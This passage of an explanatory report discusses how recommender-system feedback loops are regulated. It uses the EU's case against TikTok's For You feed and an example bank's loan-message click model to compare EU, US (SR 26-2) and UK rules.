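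In the alleged loop, a user watches or likes a video about weight loss, and the algorithm counts this as interest and recommends similar videos. If the user watches some of those too, the algorithm counts that as further interest. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that such repetition can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

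Stopping automatic retraining would not be enough to stop this kind of loop. If a model's inputs include what a user watched recently, a model that never changes can still narrow the user's feed, because the user's behaviour changes the inputs. The bank's model could do the same because it uses earlier clicks as an input. A customer who opens the loan message out of worry may see it more often the next week, even if the bank hasn't retrained the model.

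Martin reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition rather than from any single video. They also obtained internal documents and data, but officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

The Commission considers TikTok's existing measures against repetition ineffective. TikTok uses "dispersion" techniques to vary the feed, but users still see similar videos too often. Officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission says this happens with the button because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing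 time than to what users say they want.

The Commission wants TikTok to make four changes:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

The first two would replace one proxy measure with another that is probably closer to what users want. But the audit of Twitter showed that stated preferences have their own biases, so TikTok would also have to test whether the new feed was better for people.

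#### How TikTok measured its own safeguards

The DSA requires platforms to assess their risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk report TikTok produced for 2025 under this requirement. In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can affect their well-being even if every video follows the rules.

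But TikTok rated this risk together with several others, including dangerous challenges and excessive time on the platform. It rated the whole group "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that readers can't tell from these ratings how TikTok judged the risk from its recommender system.

The evidence for the lower rating is also a poor match for the risk. It includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether someone still gets five videos in a row on the same theme. TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates. It reports how many people adopted the tools that users control, but not whether those tools worked.

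The bank could easily make the same mistake. If it limited how often customers saw the loan message, it might report that it had introduced the limit and that 50,000 people had changed their settings. Neither fact would show that customers saw fewer loan messages. A better report would include the number of customers who saw the message more than 15 times in 30 days, before and after the change.

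#### TikTok's denial and the arguments about the cases

TikTok rejects the November finding. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's claims were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The spokesperson also said that TikTok has a strong record of protecting its users and gives them direct control over what they see.

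Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because they can't repeat the Commission's tests. Officials say the methods have to stay secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, though TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and challenge it. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess a foreseeable risk properly and of failing to reduce it, so it may not have to prove that the feed made particular people ill. These failures are easier to establish than the harm itself.

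Supporters of the cases argue that a platform should answer for the effects of its design. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the DSA makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on users. Isola argues that safeguards should count as effective only if they reduce how often and for how long users receive harmful sequences. However, Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable and describes the finding as easier to understand as a strategic and symbolic step.

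Martin's report cites an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, according to which a control group of about 10% of users did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old boy in the group died by suicide in February 2022 after watching a series of videos on sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation from TikTok in August 2026. The case doesn't prove that the changes would have protected him, but it is a strong reason for the bank to give its holdout group the same protections as everyone else.

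#### Where the cases stand

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. A fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. TikTok can avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts.

On 24 November 2026, Infobae reported that the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules, by Politico's count, but hadn't fined it. One of those cases, about advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok.

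Meta's latest agreement with the Commission, which the Commission made binding on 30 November, commits Meta to simplifying how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The agreement doesn't cover recommendations.

### Two EU proposals

Two proposed laws would extend these ideas, but neither is in force. The Commission proposed the first, the KIDS Act, in September 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that their investigation of TikTok had directly inspired this rule.

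The second, the Digital Fairness Act, matters more to companies like the bank. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the basis of EU consumer law since 2005. It would keep the directive's general ban on unfair practices and add safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

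Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal, despite its name, also covers offline practices. They welcome a clause under which people can count as vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not only because they belong to a category such as the elderly or the disabled. Being short of money could presumably be such a circumstance. They also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a feed that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing.

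Sibony and colleagues doubt whether the proposal is coherent enough to protect consumers effectively. For example, the Commission could update the digital entries on the list of banned practices by itself, but not the other entries. The European Parliament and the member states still have to debate the text, so the bank shouldn't treat any of these clauses as settled.

### Guidance for banks in the United States

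For 15 years, SR 11-7 was US supervisors' main guidance on how banks should manage their models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as more closely tailored to each bank's size and risks.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The bank's click model fits this definition, but its trigger doesn't, because comparing a click rate with 3.6% is simple arithmetic under a fixed rule. A bank that followed the guidance literally could therefore examine its model carefully without examining the rule that determines when the model is replaced.

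The guidance recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, and if results stay outside them, "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment may be warranted". The guidance doesn't require retraining when a threshold is missed, and it doesn't mention automatic retraining or the possibility that a model's choices distort its next training data.

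The amount of work depends on how much a model matters. For a model that a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it more important. A bank might treat a marketing model this way. But if the loan message leads to 100 loans a day to customers who are short of money, as in the earlier example, the model affects the bank's lending and deserves closer attention.

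Banks that buy a system from a supplier should still validate and monitor it, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. This would apply to a bank using a service such as Amazon Personalize.

#### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the example bank's 1,000,000 customers each had $10,000 on deposit and the bank had few other sources of funding, its assets would be about $10 billion. The guidance could still be relevant to a bank of that size if it used many complex models.

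The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies call both novel and rapidly evolving, and expect banks to apply their general risk controls to them. The guidance covers an ordinary click model, but it would not cover a language model that wrote the bank's messages or an AI agent that decided when to retrain, although these might need the most supervision.

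The guidance isn't binding. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

The agencies defend this approach by arguing that banks differ, so a practice that suits one may be wrong for another. They also cite 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. There is a good case for flexibility, since SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, which is too often for a trivial model and far too seldom for one that changes every week.

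An objection to the guidance is that a bank can decide for itself that a model is immaterial and then ignore the rest of the guidance without criticism. The risks listed in the introduction are also mainly risks to the bank, such as financial loss and errors in its accounts. A model that selects loan messages could therefore look low-risk if the messages are profitable for the bank, even if they harm some customers.

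Other US laws do bind the bank, no matter how it classifies its model. Federal law bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age.

### Rules for banks in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The bank's model would come mainly under two sets of financial rules, one covering the model and the other covering the bank's customers.

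The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, set out its expectations for models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Banks should keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, put senior managers in charge, monitor the models in use and have independent staff validate them. The statement applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but at those banks it also covers models used for other purposes. A bank with 1,000,000 customers might well not have this permission.

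The Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is much broader. Since July 2023, it has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and act on what they find. Each firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

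The bank's trigger uses only an average click rate, which measures none of these outcomes. If the bank monitored nothing else, it couldn't show that it was meeting the Duty. The FCA also warns in its guidance that a firm might not be acting in good faith if its algorithms embed or amplify bias and so produce worse results for some groups, unless it can objectively justify the difference.

The bank has to choose its own measures and be able to defend them, because the Duty doesn't set a threshold for missed payments or specify when to retrain. The Duty also doesn't require the bank to prevent every missed payment, since some borrowers lose their jobs or fall ill. Two supervisors could reasonably disagree about whether a rise in missed payments from 7.5% to 9% of loans was a foreseeable harm.

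### Which rules bind the example bank

The table assumes that the bank operates in one place at a time and uses the system only to choose messages, with a separate model to assess loan applications:

| Place | Rule | Does it bind the bank? | Evidence the bank would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR | Yes | A record of objections, proof that objectors' data are missing from new training data, and an assessment of the risks of profiling |
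| EU | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | The messages themselves, and checks that they don't mislead or pressure customers |
| EU | Consumer credit law | Yes, for the loan message | Clear cost information, and a proper assessment of each borrower |
| EU | AI Act, banned practices | Yes | The loan message's share of displays, loans taken and missed payments among customers who are short of money |
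| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | Only for the model that assesses applications, from 2 December 2027 | Measures against feedback loops, a monitoring plan and the changes specified in advance |
| EU | DSA | No | None |
| UK | UK GDPR | Yes | As in the EU, with the UK's own rules on automated decisions |
| UK | Consumer Duty | Yes | Outcomes for each customer group, action on poor outcomes and the board's yearly review |
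| UK | SS1/23 | Only with permission to use its own capital models | A list of models, their risk ranking, independent validation and monitoring results |
| US | SR 26-2 | No, it is guidance | Reasons for the model's risk ranking, the bank's thresholds and what it did when results crossed them |
| US | Laws on abusive practices and credit discrimination | Yes | Complaints, who saw which offers, and results by group |

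Since 20 November 2026, a new EU consumer credit directive has required lenders to tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data. This would clearly apply if the app offered a customer a loan on terms calculated for her. It is less clear whether it applies to a standard loan advertisement that a model chose to show her. The bank could avoid the doubt by putting a short notice beside the advertisement.

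Much of the evidence in the table comes from the bank's log, its lending records and its release records. Data protection law applies to these records too, so the bank has to restrict access to them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

The rules differ most over a loop that hasn't yet caused measurable harm. Suppose the loan message's share among customers who are short of money has doubled, but the first new loans are less than 90 days old. Only Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires action against the loop itself, and it doesn't cover systems that only choose messages. In the UK, the Consumer Duty would probably still require the bank to act, because the harm is foreseeable. In the EU, the bank would have to reconsider whether its profiling was still lawful, but no rule would clearly require it to stop retraining. In the US, SR 26-2 would give the bank good reasons to investigate,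 but its supervisor couldn't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance.
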